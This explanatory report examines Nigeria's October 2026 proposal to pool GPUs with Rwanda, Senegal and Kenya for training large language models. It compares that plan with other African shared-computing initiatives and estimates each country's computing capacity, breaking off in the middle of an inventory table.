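# Nigeria's proposal to pool African computing power for large-scale AI

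## What did Nigeria propose in October 2026?

In October 2026 Nigeria proposed that African countries pool their computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) to take on work too large for any one of them. The director of Nigeria's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (NCAIR) made the proposal at BUILD 2026, a conference on shared computing held in Abuja, the Nigerian capital, on 21 and 22 October. The director was standing in for the minister of communications, innovation and digital economy. *Infrastructures IA : Le Nigéria propose de mutualiser la puissance de calcul*, an article by Camara for the Senegalese news site PressAfrik, gives the fullest account. Nigeria would link its graphics processors to those of Rwanda, Senegal and Kenya, and the four countries would use the combined machines to develop large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as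 ChatGPT.

Camara gives cost and the limits of African infrastructure as the reasons. Processing power for AI, or "compute", is scarce on the continent. Tredger (2026), in *Infrastructure fundamental for Africa to realise AI ambitions*, quotes Boyd Chislett of Cassava Technologies, which builds data centres in Africa, as saying that the continent has a fifth of the world's people but less than 1% of the data centre facilities. Chislett has capacity to sell, so he benefits if the gap looks wide, but the organisers of BUILD 2026 complained of much the same shortages.

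### The machines and the work they do

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It converts the words so far into numbers, then multiplies and adds them with billions of stored numbers, through many layers, to calculate a probability for every possible next piece. Training sets the stored numbers, and what the model can do depends on them. During training, the software gives the model a passage, compares its prediction with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right word likelier. For a large model, this continues for trillions of words. Inference happens after training, when someone types a question and the finished model calculates an answer without changing the stored numbers.

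Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does thousands of these multiplications at once. Engineers designed it to draw images for video games, but it also suits AI very well. Training a large model takes far more GPUs than fit in one machine, so operators wire many machines together into a cluster, normally inside one building, where short, fast cables let the GPUs combine their results after every small step. Discussions of AI in Africa turn quickly to electricity because clusters need so much of it. Chislett estimates that 40,000 GPUs need over 100 megawatts of capacity, or about 2.5 kilowatts each. Cassava recently opened a cluster of 2,000 GPUs in Cape Town, as Tredger reports, which would need about five megawatts at that rate.

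Operators allocate and price compute in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour. In February 2026, according to UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026), the AI Hub for Sustainable Development and the Italian computing centre Cineca announced 1.5 million GPU-hours for 130 innovators across Africa. That is an average of about 11,500 each, enough to keep 16 GPUs busy for a month. A cluster of 2,000 GPUs running continuously would use the full 1.5 million in about 31 days. The unit is only a rough measure, since an old chip does much less work in an hour than a new one. A total in GPU-hours also doesn't show how many GPUs can work on the same task at once, which matters a great deal for the Nigerian proposal.

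### What "pooling" could mean

In job sharing, each task runs at one site, but users from any member country may apply for computing time there. In cross-site training, several sites connected by a network train one model at the same time.

In a hypothetical pool of four clusters with 100, 200, 300 and 400 GPUs, job sharing would give every member a chance to use the 400-GPU cluster. The owner of the smallest cluster would gain a lot, but the owner of the largest would gain little, because it could at best send everyday work to the other members and free its own machines for one long run. Only cross-site training would use all 1,000 GPUs for a single model, though the slower links between countries would waste some of that capacity.

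Camara's wording leans towards cross-site training. It uses the verb *interconnecter* and the noun *agrégation*, and the promised result is a model that none of the four countries could manage alone. Job sharing would not let the country with the biggest cluster train a larger model than it already can. Whitehead (2026), in *Nigeria Proposes Pooling Africa’s Compute for Large-Scale AI Work*, published on the news site iAfrica on 23 October, summarises the offer more broadly, saying that African countries would pool their resources so that researchers across the continent could run large-scale AI work. That description fits job sharing just as well. Camara's wording is also weak evidence, because clusters behind a single application desk are "interconnected" in a sense too, and the proposal came from a minister's stand-in addressing a conference, not from a technical specification.

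Camara's account is also ambiguous in saying that the countries would together *develop* models that none of them could *run* (*exécuter*) alone. Developing a model means training it, while running it, in the technical sense, means inference, which can be done with far less hardware. A model of a trillion numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, which fits on one or two servers with eight recent GPUs each. Almost any government willing to buy a few servers could therefore run such a model, at least until very large numbers of people wanted answers at the same time, so the remark would be wrong if taken literally. More probably, the director said in English that no country could "run" such work, in the loose sense of carrying it out, which is also how Whitehead uses the verb. On that reading, the claim is about training and is much more plausible.

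It is also unclear which GPUs count as Nigerian. The phrase could cover only state-owned GPUs, or every GPU in the country, including those of private companies whose consent the government would need.

### The speaker and the minister

All of this comes from reported speech. Camara credits the Nigerian press, and neither a transcript nor the original Nigerian report has surfaced. Whitehead may well have used the same report, in which case the two accounts are little stronger evidence than one. There is no particular reason to doubt that NCAIR's director made a proposal of this kind, but whether it meant job sharing or cross-site training depends on the exact wording, which is less certain.

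Camara gives the speaker's office but not their name. *Nigeria's Digital Economy*, from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, lists a Dr Bunmi Ajala as "National Director" at the communications ministry. That title would fit the head of NCAIR, but the entry doesn't name a centre, so identifying Ajala as the speaker is a guess.

The accounts appear to disagree about whether the minister attended. Camara says the director represented the minister, while Tokede (2026), in *Nigeria*, an article for the Lagos newspaper ThisDay, lists the minister in the audience for the keynote address by Melanie Hui, chief executive of the philanthropic organisation Luminate. Both could be right if the minister attended one session and sent the director to another. Tokede may also have taken the guest list from the opening of Hui's speech, where speakers customarily greet the dignitaries they expect, whether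 or not they are present. Tokede's dating is loose too, since the article appeared on 2 November and places the keynote "yesterday", ten days after the conference closed. If Camara is right about the director's role, the proposal carried the ministry's authority whether or not the minister was in the room.

### BUILD 2026

The proposal matched the theme of the event, which the organisers called in full "Africa's Shared Compute and AI Infrastructure Conference". The Nigeria AI Collective hosted the conference under the leadership of the ministry behind the proposal, according to the organisers' own description, Build Conference's *Building Africa’s Shared Compute and AI Infrastructure* (2026). TechCabal's *Unveiling Nigeria’s AI Collective Ecosystem* describes the Collective as a community of practice, meaning a network of people and institutions working on the same subject. The photograph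 of its unveiling shows Bosun Tijani, as communications minister, beside the heads of Data Science Nigeria, the Policy Innovation Centre and Lagos Business School. Techeconomy reports that Data Science Nigeria is one of the Collective's implementing partners.

Who paid for the conference is harder to establish. The organisers put everyone under one heading, "Partners & Sponsors", without separating those who gave money from those who lent a name. The list includes:

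- the ministry and NCAIR itself;
- the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, Luminate and AI Collaborative;
- Data Science Nigeria, Lagos Business School and CJID.

The foundations are the likeliest funders. Two of them also supplied prominent speakers, Hui for Luminate and John Palfrey, MacArthur's president.

The organisers divided the programme into six tracks. Infrastructure covered energy and shared compute, and Economy covered growth, private investment and jobs. Digital Sovereignty covered Africa's control over the data, machines and software it depends on, and its collective bargaining power when other parts of the world set rules for AI. Governance & Ethics covered standards and oversight, Tech Justice covered access and local ownership, and Innovation Catalysis covered turning African research into products. Nigeria's proposal belongs partly under Infrastructure, because it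 is a way to get more computing done, and partly under Digital Sovereignty, because Africans would control the machines.

In their statement of aims, the organisers promised a roadmap for governments to encourage African multinational companies to take up AI infrastructure. NCAIR's director had described a different route, in which states connect the GPUs they have. Build Conference also named severe shortfalls in power, connectivity, skilled people and network bandwidth, but declared that the infrastructure would "undoubtedly" come. The bandwidth shortage matters to the proposal because connecting GPUs in Abuja, Kigali, Dakar and Nairobi depends more on good long-distance links than building one large cluster would.

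The pooling idea does not seem to have dominated the two days. *Premium Times Reports Palfrey Urged Africa to Tie AI Spending* (2026), EconoTimes' digest of Nigerian coverage, does not mention it. Palfrey's fireside chat was titled "Capital, Talent, and Trust", according to Hashim's *MacArthur President urges Africa to move from AI talk to action* (2026), and he asked that AI projects show results in health care, disability inclusion and gender equity. Hui came closer to the argument for pooling when she warned, according to EconoTimes, that Africa could end up supplying data, minerals and labour while others control the infrastructure and take more of the economic value. A shared African pool of compute would be one answer to that, but Tokede, who reports her keynote at more length, does not record her proposing one. She based her optimism on other evidence, such as the action Nigeria's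 competition authority took against Meta.

### How far the proposal has got

Nigeria has publicly stated its intention and named the partners it wants, but as of early December 2026 no budget, timetable, technical design or signed text for the proposal has become public. Some of these may exist privately, since the organisers planned closed-door roundtables between governments, industry and investors alongside the open sessions.

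Two Nigerian national programmes are easily confused with the proposal but are not part of it. The National Digital Cloud Policy aims to attract $750 million of private investment within 24 months, including for data centres and cloud services, as Whitehead (2026) reported in August in *Nigeria Targets $750m in Cloud and AI Infrastructure Investment Within 24 Months*. This could increase what Nigeria has to contribute, if the investors come and agree to share, but it does not fund links to Kigali or Dakar. The other programme is the Nigeria AI Scaling Hub. Tijani, quoted by Techeconomy, described it as a platform to help Nigerian projects grow from pilots to wide use, partly by widening access to "shared compute". The same phrase appears in the conference's name, but the hub's sharing is among Nigerian researchers, companies and public bodies.

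The idea was not new to the ministry, which had convened a leadership summit on shared AI infrastructure for Africa in 2025 with Nigeria's information technology agency, NITDA. allAfrica's *Nigeria* covers the summit by reporting on the delegation from Plateau State. According to Camara, the October 2026 proposal added named first partners and a specific use for the machines.

Nigeria named Rwanda, Senegal and Kenya as partners, but it is unclear whether their governments had agreed beforehand or have responded since. An offer to interconnect GPUs has little value until the other owners accept it. Kenya has recently joined Nigeria in a similar venture. *GSMA and Five African Governments Launch ATLAS Umoja AI* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the two countries, with Benin, Namibia and Togo, launched a joint effort with the GSMA, the trade body of mobile phone operators, to build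 AI models. Rwanda and Senegal are not among those five countries.

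## What other plans are there for shared computing in Africa?

All four countries had promised to share computing power well before NCAIR's director spoke in Abuja. In April 2025 they signed a continental declaration pledging to build regional data centres and connect them with a fast network. Some months later Nigeria and Kenya backed a written call for African leaders to pool their resources. As far as is publicly known, neither has led to a shared machine. African researchers and companies have meanwhile received computing time from an Italian supercomputer and a private company, not from their governments acting together.

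### The African Union's strategy

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) makes the general case for sharing. Ministers from the Union's 55 member states adopted it in Accra that July. The Union wrote that most African countries lack powerful computers with advanced GPUs in their universities and research institutions. Researchers could in principle use machines abroad through international university networks, but they have too little bandwidth and face rules about where data may go. Both obstacles would also affect a link between African cities such as Abuja and Dakar.

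The Union saw economies of scale in "sharing computing platforms", but the actions it proposed fall well short of that and do not include a shared machine. On computing, it proposed to study what infrastructure AI needs, hold forums and encourage investment. On cooperation between African states, it proposed workshops, exchanges of experts, joint research programmes and a common instrument for moving data across borders. The data instrument would help a computing pool a good deal.

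The Union wanted African governments and companies to supply most of the money, so that control would stay on the continent, and it proposed a regional fund for "responsible AI development" without naming an amount. Its timetable set aside 2025 and 2026 for governance rules, national strategies and fundraising, and 2027 for a review. The core projects start only in 2028, so the Union isn't yet late in delivering compute.

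The African Union has so far produced mostly rules and committees. The Institute for Security Studies' *Infrastructure a must to boost Africa's artificial intelligence sovereignty* (2026), written after the Union's Peace and Security Council discussed AI in April, credits the Union with progress on norms. It also reports that some experts think the Union is trying to regulate something Africa does not own. The institute, an African think tank, puts the continent's annual investment needs at $130–170 billion, of which about $80 billion is met. Those figures seem to cover infrastructure of every kind, so they are little guide to the price of GPUs, but they show that computing must compete with other infrastructure for the same public money.

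### The Kigali declaration and its $60 billion fund

Governments went further on 4 April 2025, at the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali. AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a trade show's reprint of the full text, has three pledges on compute:

- to deploy "distributed sovereign compute infrastructure" for every region of the continent, meaning machines in many places under African control;
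- to give universities, research centres and startups affordable access to high-performance computing;
- to establish regional data centres with such computers and connect them through a continental high-speed network.

The third pledge is close to what Nigeria proposed eighteen months later. A fast network between centres would be useful for sharing jobs and necessary for training a model across sites, but the signatories did not say which use they had in mind. They set no deadlines and did not divide the costs.

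Accounts differ on how many states signed the declaration. The South African news site IT-Online reports that 49 members of the African Union signed, which may be an early count. The Star's *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI Declaration at global summit* (2025) counts 54 signatories, including the Union. The declaration's own list also has 54, made up of 52 countries, the Union and Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments on digital policy. Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and Kenya are all on the list, so Nigeria could present its proposal to the other three as a way to keep a promise they have already made.

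The declaration is better known for announcing a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, which would combine public, private and philanthropic capital to pay for infrastructure, African AI companies, training and research. The Africa Green Compute Coalition, a group that includes Cineca, has estimated the continent's shortfall in compute investment at $30 billion, according to UNDP, which is half the fund's announced size.

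There is little evidence that the $60 billion fund is operating. The declaration does not list who would contribute or how much, and no large payment into the fund has become public. In November 2026 a former president of the African Development Bank was proposing a new and much smaller AI fund, which suggests that the larger one was not yet investing.

### The Africa AI Council

The declaration's most visible result is the Africa AI Council, a committee that the signatories endorsed under Smart Africa's leadership. Smart Africa's board, chaired by Rwanda's president Paul Kagame, formally established it that November. allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025), a press release, describes the council's mandate as making strategic recommendations. In that account, the council has no budget of its own and no authority over anyone's computers.

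The membership is more promising for the Nigerian proposal. Seven of the 15 seats went to ministers, including Tijani of Nigeria, William Kabogo of Kenya and Paula Ingabire of Rwanda. Of the four countries, only Senegal has no minister among the members. The eight independent members include executives from Microsoft and Google. Both companies rent out computing power, so they have a commercial interest in how African governments choose to get it.

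In March 2026, at a trade fair in Barcelona, Smart Africa signed an agreement with MeetKai, a Los Angeles company, for a pilot in five African countries, which the council is to supervise (We Are Tech Africa, 2026). MeetKai would install its MKA1 system on machines inside each country. The partners call the result a "sovereign AI stack", meaning hardware and software that let a government control where its data is stored, how models are developed and who runs the applications. It would first be used in public services such as health care and education, in local languages.

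Each of the five governments would get its own installation, and the announcement did not include a plan to connect them, so this plan is closer to the opposite of pooling. The "sovereignty" is also partial because a foreign company supplies the system, though local hosting would still protect a government from having a distant cloud service cut off. If the five ran identical software, linking them later would be easier than linking five clusters from different suppliers. The partners gave no figures for GPUs or cost. They said in March that they would name the countries within weeks, but it is unclear whether they have done so or installed anything.

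### The ministers in Cape Town

Nigeria made its clearest earlier commitment at a ministerial forum held beside AfricaCom, a telecoms trade fair in Cape Town, probably in November 2025. South Africa's communications ministry and the African Telecommunications Union hosted the forum. According to IT-Online, representatives of Malawi, Kenya, Nigeria, Namibia and Uganda issued a joint communique committing themselves to develop shared AI infrastructure. They also asked other African leaders to pool "resources and investment" into shared AI projects and centres of excellence.

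That wording suggests joint spending on new centres. Nigeria's later proposal starts with GPUs the partners already own, which is cheaper and quicker to begin but limits the pool to that hardware.

The forum also heard from Hover Gao, president for sub-Saharan Africa at Huawei, which sells equipment for AI computing centres. Gao recommended a Chinese model in which one national centre serves government, industry and researchers, so that they don't each buy their own machines. This would save money within a country, but if every African state followed the advice, states would still duplicate one another's centres. Gao did mention regional centres as an alternative.

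After the forum, the African Telecommunications Union was to collect progress reports from the participating countries, and further work was to focus on targets for access and affordability. It is unclear whether any reports have appeared. Nigeria's proposal may be a follow-up of sorts, though Rwanda and Senegal did not sign the communique and three of the five countries that did are not part of the Nigerian plan.

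### A shared cluster in Cape Town

The African Compute Initiative is the closest to a working example of job sharing, although its machines are not running yet. In March 2026 the University of Cape Town's *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative* (2026) announced a GPU cluster in the university's data centre. The British foreign ministry and Canada's International Development Research Centre are funding it through a £58 million programme. They are also funding research, through the Mozilla Foundation, a partner in the initiative, into how fairly users are treated.

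The university calls this the largest GPU cluster dedicated to AI research in African higher education. That is a narrow category, and the university has not said how many GPUs it will buy. IDRC's *Africa Compute Initiative* puts the project's funding at 8.37 million Canadian dollars (roughly US$6 million) over 36 months. If a recent GPU with its share of a server costs about US$40,000, the whole sum would buy around 150. The real number should be lower unless other money arrives, because the project also covers rented cloud time and a study of what African researchers need. The planned solar panels should generate 220–240 megawatt-hours a year, enough to run about ten GPUs around the clock at the 2.5 kilowatts per GPU that Chislett's estimate implies.

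The cluster is mainly for academics and will serve the university's own staff and students, along with AI laboratories elsewhere in Africa that the British and Canadian funders already support. The university expects about 100 active users in the first year and aims for 300 at five or more institutions by the end of the third year. Companies may later be able to pay for time on it.

Two features of the design would suit a pool of countries. Federated login lets a researcher in Nairobi sign in to a partner institution's system with a Kenyan university's credentials, so nobody has to maintain a separate continental list of users. Researchers with unreliable internet can also prepare a job offline, send it when a connection is available and collect the results later. This works because a submitted job runs without further input from the researcher, but cross-site training would depend on the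 connection throughout. The university has run ilifu, a shared system for astronomers and biologists that now has more than 600 active users, since 2015. It will reuse ilifu's software, so the technical risk looks low.

The African Compute Initiative's plans were still unsettled in June 2026. Thwani (2026), in *African Compute Initiative's inception workshop advances shared vision for AI infrastructure*, describes its first workshop, on 7 and 8 May, as a working session to test assumptions, with the technical architecture to be refined afterwards. Nobody has used its GPU-hours yet. The initiative aims to be running within 12 months of its announcement, by about March 2027.

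Rob Simmonds, who helps run ilifu, argued at the workshop that speed and reliability matter more than peak performance, because a cluster loses most of its value in its first 18 months. This is a problem for any plan that needs four governments to agree first, because GPUs bought a year before a treaty is signed will have lost much of their value before they run a shared job.

Georgina Rakotonirainy, a statistician at the university, raised the problem of allocation. Fairness could mean equal shares of the machine, equal waiting times, equal access for each institution or extra room for groups that have had little, and these can conflict. If one university wants a single run that would fill the cluster for a month and another has 200 small jobs, equal waiting times would let the long run take the whole machine when its turn came, while equal shares would stretch it over two months or more.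 Universities could leave such a dispute to a committee, but a state that has contributed GPUs might withdraw over it.

### The Nairobi hours

The 1.5 million GPU-hours announced in Nairobi in February 2026 are for African users, but the computing takes place on Leonardo, a supercomputer in Bologna that Cineca operates. According to UNDP's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global*, for example, Crane AI Labs used Leonardo to process Luganda, a Ugandan language, and was the first African language technology company to run a model on a European supercomputer.

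The intended users were startups rather than universities. NextBillion's *AI Hub Compute Accelerator Programme Application* invited firms from 14 priority African countries. It offered 20 places to companies that had a proven product and needed compute immediately, and 100 to younger companies. The Standard's *Kenya, Italy hand 120 African startups keys to AI revolution* reports that the organisers chose the 120 startups from more than 300 applicants and supported them from November 2025 to April 2026. UNDP gives a slightly higher figure of 130 innovators, for reasons that are unclear. If the two groups are largely the same, the programme was already half over at the time of the February announcement.

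It is harder to say how much of the time the firms used. Officials have described the hours as announced, mobilised, distributed and deployed, none of which means that firms used them. The closest evidence is a statement by the Embassy of Italy in Nairobi that more than 50 startups were running live workloads. That number covers the whole AI Hub, including firms using $3 million of cloud credits from Microsoft and Amazon, so fewer were probably running on Leonardo. By June 2026 the hub was listing "1.5M GPU Hours Deployed" among its results, according to the embassy's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* (2026). This is exactly the amount first announced, so it seems to be the time Cineca made available, and metered usage would be more informative.

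Sources differ on where the 1.5 million hours came from. The Standard reports Italy's ambassador as saying that they came through Cineca, Amazon and Microsoft together. UNDP quotes the same ambassador as attributing the hours to Cineca and mentioning the two companies' credits separately. UNDP's version fits the embassy's figures and is more likely.

Finland has since made a similar offer to help South African researchers get time on its Lumi supercomputer (van Rooyen, 2026, *A Finnish supercomputer could help close South Africa's AI computing gap*). Such offers give African users access to large, well-run machines within months, but the host remains free to end the arrangement. Nigeria and the speakers at BUILD 2026 wanted to reduce this dependence on hosts.

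### Cassava and the Rockefeller Foundation

The GPUs in Cassava's scheme are in Africa, but they belong to the company and sit in its own data centres. In November 2025 the Rockefeller Foundation (2025) announced that Cassava would provide computing capacity to several of the foundation's grantees, who work in eight countries, including Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda but not Senegal. Cassava plans to add sites in East, West and North Africa to its existing service.

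Only existing Rockefeller grantees were eligible, and the partners named the first three: Digital Green, which advises small farmers in Ethiopia and Kenya; Jacaranda Health, which supports mothers in Kenya; and Rising Academies, a school company in four countries. Each wants AI for a particular service, and such work mostly means adapting and running an existing model. The announcement did not include the number of GPU-hours, the price or who would pay it. It is also unknown whether the three have used much.

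Cassava has since put seed money into a broader scheme, the AI Skills and Compute Africa Foundation in Kigali. ITWeb Africa's *AISCA launches to close Africa’s AI compute gap* reports plans for compute grants to 25,000 innovators and compute with technical support for 10,000 researchers. That is far more people than the 300 users Cape Town hopes for, but without a total of GPU-hours, it could mean very little time for each person. The grants are partly a way for Cassava to find future customers, but that doesn't make them less useful to the people who get them.

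UNDP has its own plan for computing hardware in African countries. *Africa's AI Moment* presents the agency's "timbuktoo" compute nodes as places where people from several countries could work together while each country keeps control of its data. Nigeria would have to offer its partners a similar assurance.

### Two plans for ten billion dollars

Two separate $10 billion proposals were circulating in the autumn of 2026. Akinwumi Adesina, a Nigerian and the former president of the African Development Bank, made the newer one in a keynote at an Oxford Global Think Tank conference, about two weeks after BUILD 2026. Odoh (2026), in *Former AfDB President Adesina Proposes $10bn To Fund Africa’s AI Technology*, quotes him as calling the fund an anchor for raising $50 billion over ten years for African science, technology and industry. Whitehead (2026), in *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa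 at the Front*, gives its name as the Africa AI Frontier Technology Fund. Adesina warned, much as Hui had in Abuja, that Africa would otherwise depend on others. But he no longer runs a bank, and his speech did not commit anyone's money.

The bank is working with UNDP on the other plan, the AI 10 Billion Initiative. The partners launched its design phase at the Nairobi forum in February 2026, when the possible uses included "core data infrastructure" and regional data embassies, which are data centres that a state keeps in another country but under its own laws. By October, according to UNDP (2026), the partners wanted to bring together $1 billion a year for ten years, starting in five countries and reaching twenty by the end of 2027. In each country they would identify where AI could raise productivity, prepare projects that investors could finance, and then bring in the investors.

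Most of the money would therefore come from others, and the partners would mainly organise it. In February the partners expected up to 45 million jobs, but in October they wrote of contributing to 25 million, so their forecasts deserve little weight. The bank still has reason to continue. *Africa Is Missing Out on the Global AI Investment Boom, AfDB Warns* (Whitehead, 2026) reports the bank's November warning that Africa was getting only limited benefits from the worldwide boom in AI and computing investment.

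### What Nigeria's proposal adds

The idea of sharing computing power predates Nigeria's proposal, and Nigeria had already signed up to it twice. The proposal is new because it is small and specific. Four GPU owners can agree on terms that 52 signatories probably never will. Their goal is also a definite product, a language model, so anyone could check in two years whether the four countries had built it. The other plans mostly lack a goal that can be checked this way.

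None of the existing bodies could carry out the proposal alone. The African Union might adopt it as a core project for 2028 if asked at the 2027 review, but that would delay it by more than a year. Cassava has the GPUs, but using them would make the project a rental contract instead of a pool. The Cape Town cluster has a good method for sharing jobs but far too few machines for a large model. None of the schemes, including the best funded, has announced a plan to train one model at several sites, so if the four countries intend to do that, they would have no African scheme to copy.

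A combination of these plans is more plausible. The Africa AI Council already includes three of the four ministers, and it could invite Senegal and settle the political questions. The African Development Bank and UNDP are looking for projects to prepare and could pay for a technical study, if they accept that a shared cluster raises productivity. The University of Cape Town has promised a toolkit for other universities that want to copy its system, and the four countries could use it to open their clusters to each other's researchers fairly soon. The value of this job sharing would depend on how many GPUs they have to share.

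## How much computing power do the four countries have?

The four governments appear to control very few GPUs, and none of them seems to have published a count. Camara's account of the proposal has no numbers either. Private companies own most of the computing power in the four countries, and they usually describe it in megawatts or dollars rather than by the number of chips.

A megawatt figure measures how much electricity a data centre can supply to its equipment. Ten megawatts could run 4,000 GPUs, at the 2.5 kilowatts each that Chislett's estimate implies. The same power could also run the ordinary servers that banks and phone companies use, but those servers are nearly useless for training a large model. Techpoint Africa reports that most Nigerian data centres were not designed for AI, so they run ordinary servers.

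### Nigeria's public machines

NCAIR, the centre that proposed linking Africa's GPUs, lists 100 virtual CPUs, 100 gigabytes of memory, 100 terabytes of storage and no GPUs on its website. All of this capacity is on the cloud of Galaxy Backbone, the state-owned company that runs government networks and data centres. A virtual CPU is a slice of an ordinary processor, and one modern server can supply more than 200 of them.

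*Former Minister, Isa Pantami, slams Bosun Tijani for relaunching NCAIR* (Akintaro, 2024) quotes Tijani, the minister, as saying when he relaunched the centre in April 2024 that it had access to over 2,500 virtual CPUs and a petabyte of storage, ten times what the website lists. The website may be out of date, although the same page links to a report from April 2026. "Access" could also include machines belonging to others, since Tijani announced a partnership with a private data centre company, 21st Century Technologies, at about the same time. Even 2,500 virtual CPUs would be only about ten servers, and he didn't mention GPUs.

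If the Nigerian state has GPUs, they are probably in the newer platform it launched in June 2026 through the Nigeria AI Scaling Hub. *NAISH* (Onyemachi, 2026) reports that Galaxy Backbone hosts this "national shared AI compute infrastructure" with support from the Gates Foundation, but does not give the number of chips. *Nigeria inaugurates AI scaling hub, unveils $7.5m fund for public sector innovation* (Oluokun, 2026) reports that the foundation committed $7.5 million over three years, which also has to pay for technical assistance, policy support and partnerships. At $40,000 for a GPU and its share of a server, the whole grant would buy 187 GPUs, which is a rough upper limit, and a third of it would buy about 60.

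The government may have added its own money. Galaxy Backbone also has a general cloud platform, which it began offering to startups at a subsidised price in May, according to TechAfrica News' *GBB Partners ONDI to Deliver Subsidised Sovereign Cloud Services for Nigerian Startups* (2026). Nigeria could lend time on that platform fairly easily, but it is unclear whether the platform includes GPUs.

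### Private data centres in Lagos

Nigeria's private capacity is much larger and growing. Techpoint Africa counts 25 data centres with about 86 megawatts in operation, and more than 320 megawatts under construction or planned. The article also gives an "operational IT load" of just over 30 megawatts. The 86 megawatts may be the power the buildings could supply, and the 30 megawatts the power their equipment draws.

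Kasi Cloud's campus in Lekki is the best known of the new sites. NCAIR (2026), in a compilation of results from two years of the national AI strategy, lists 100 megawatts of "Kasi Cloud Capacity", but the campus would reach about that figure only when complete, according to Wolfenden (2026) in *Kasi Cloud Datacenters Flags Off West Africa’s First AI-Ready Hyperscale Data Centre*. The first building opened on 19 May 2026. Techpoint Africa puts the first phase at 5.5 megawatts, while Oladimeji (2026), in *Kasi Cloud & Data Centers Opens Initial Phase of 100MW Facility*, reports that the company has not disclosed the building's capacity.

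At 5.5 megawatts, the building would have room for about 2,200 GPUs. It may contain far fewer, or none. Kasi Cloud is offering the site to companies, banks and government agencies (Kasi Cloud, 2026), and customers of such data centres often own the servers.

Dinesh Balsingh, chief executive of the mobile operator Airtel Nigeria, said in August 2025 that the first batch of GPUs for the company's Eko Atlantic site had arrived, according to TechCabal's *Airtel bets on AI with $120 million data centre*. The number and type of chips are not public. Airtel then expected to open the 38-megawatt site in 2026, but Techpoint Africa now gives a target of 2028. If the GPUs stay in storage until then, they will lose most of their value, going by Simmonds's estimate of 18 months. Airtel may be using them elsewhere.

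MTN, Airtel's main competitor, completed the first phase of a data centre in Ikeja in July 2025 and planned to add GPUs in a second phase by late 2026. It is unclear whether the GPUs have arrived. NCAIR's compilation also includes an AI cloud planned by two companies, BCN and Zadara, but does not give its size.

The best evidence of GPUs being used in Nigeria comes from a much smaller company, Udutech, whose founder Alex Tsado used to work for the chipmaker Nvidia. Udutech opened its Africa GPU Hub in Lagos in August 2025. According to TechCabal's *Nigeria’s next big export isn’t oil, it’s AI computing power*, Udutech rents out time on local servers and on clusters elsewhere in Africa and beyond, so only part of its capacity is in Nigeria. AfricaNewsAnalysis' *How a former Nvidia employee is ensuring Africa has access to AI* (2026) describes one customer, the AfriLabs network of innovation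 hubs, which used GPUs in Nigeria to train a model for a project on gender bias in African-language data. The computing took 18 hours. The hub clearly works, but a job that short could have run on one server.

Tsado's non-profit, Alliance4AI, has also collected about $8 million worth of GPUs for students and innovation hubs across Africa. That would be about 200 GPUs at $40,000 each, or considerably more if they are older or cheaper models.

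### Kenya and the Olkaria plan

Kenya has 19 data centres, more than any other country in East Africa, according to allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026), reprinted from the Kigali newspaper The New Times. The equipment in all of East Africa's data centres draws about 30 megawatts, less than the capacity Airtel plans for its Lagos site.

The most likely place for a large number of GPUs in Kenya is iXAfrica's campus in Nairobi. Tsado and Robin Miller, writing for the World Economic Forum, report that the campus is operating and that iXAfrica partnered with the phone company Safaricom in 2025 to offer "AI-ready" infrastructure. The term usually means that a site has enough power and cooling for densely packed GPUs, whether or not any are installed. The Kenyan state has its own data centre at Konza, the technology city it is building outside Nairobi, but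 the number of GPUs there is unknown.

In 2024 Microsoft and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, announced an investment of more than $1 billion, centred on a geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria, in Kenya's Rift Valley. They planned to start at 100 megawatts and grow to 1,000. Sources disagree about what happened next. GSMA's *Bridging the new digital divide* describes an Olkaria data centre as if it already existed, and Tsado and Miller call the geothermal sites there "under development". allAfrica reported in June 2026 that the project did not proceed. This last account is probably right, since it is the most recent and quotes Sandy Okoth of Invest Kenya, the government's investment agency.

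By Okoth's figures, the project's 1,000 megawatts would have been a third of the roughly 3,000 that Kenya produces and about 42% of its peak consumption. Both are below his claim that it would have used more than half of the country's power. The first 100 megawatts would have fitted easily within the 600-megawatt gap between production and peak consumption. Okoth considered risk the main obstacle, because G42 reportedly wanted government guarantees for the full expansion, and taxpayers would have had to pay if the private project failed. A shared African cluster would carry the same kind of risk on a smaller scale, since somebody would have to cover its bills if users didn't come.

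### Rwanda and Senegal

Rwanda has three data centres, according to allAfrica, and it is unclear whether any of them has GPUs. University laboratories in Kigali, as in the other capitals, probably have a few GPUs, but these would add little to a pool.

Senegal has two public computing facilities, a national data centre that opened in 2021 and a national supercomputer, both in Diamniadio, a new town outside Dakar. The French company Atos supplied the supercomputer, which has a peak speed of about 0.54 petaflops, or 540 trillion calculations a second. Nvidia rates a single H100, a GPU it launched in 2022, at 67 trillion calculations a second of the same high-precision kind, so one server with eight H100s matches the supercomputer's peak speed. The server would probably be much faster for AI, which needs less precise arithmetic. It is unclear how much of the time the supercomputer is running.

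Speeds like these are comparable only when they are measured using numbers of the same length. *Local AI cloud project puts over 400 Nvidia GPUs to work* (Moyo, 2026) reports on a private South African cluster with an expected speed of 7.2 exaflops, apparently over 13,000 times that of Senegal's machine. That is about 18 petaflops per GPU, which a current chip can reach only with very short, imprecise numbers, whereas scientific supercomputers are rated on numbers 16 times as long.

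### The inventory

| Country | Site | Owner | Size | GPUs and type | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | NCAIR's cloud capacity | State | 100 virtual CPUs, or 2,500 by the minister's account | None listed | Running |
| Nigeria | AI Scaling Hub's shared compute | State host, Gates Foundation support | Unknown | Unknown | Launched June 2026 |
| Nigeria | Kasi Cloud, Lekki | Company, with a state fund among its backers | 5.5 MW at first, 100 MW planned | Unknown | First building open |
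| Nigeria | Airtel, Eko Atlantic | Company | 38 MW | First batch received, number and type unknown | Under construction |
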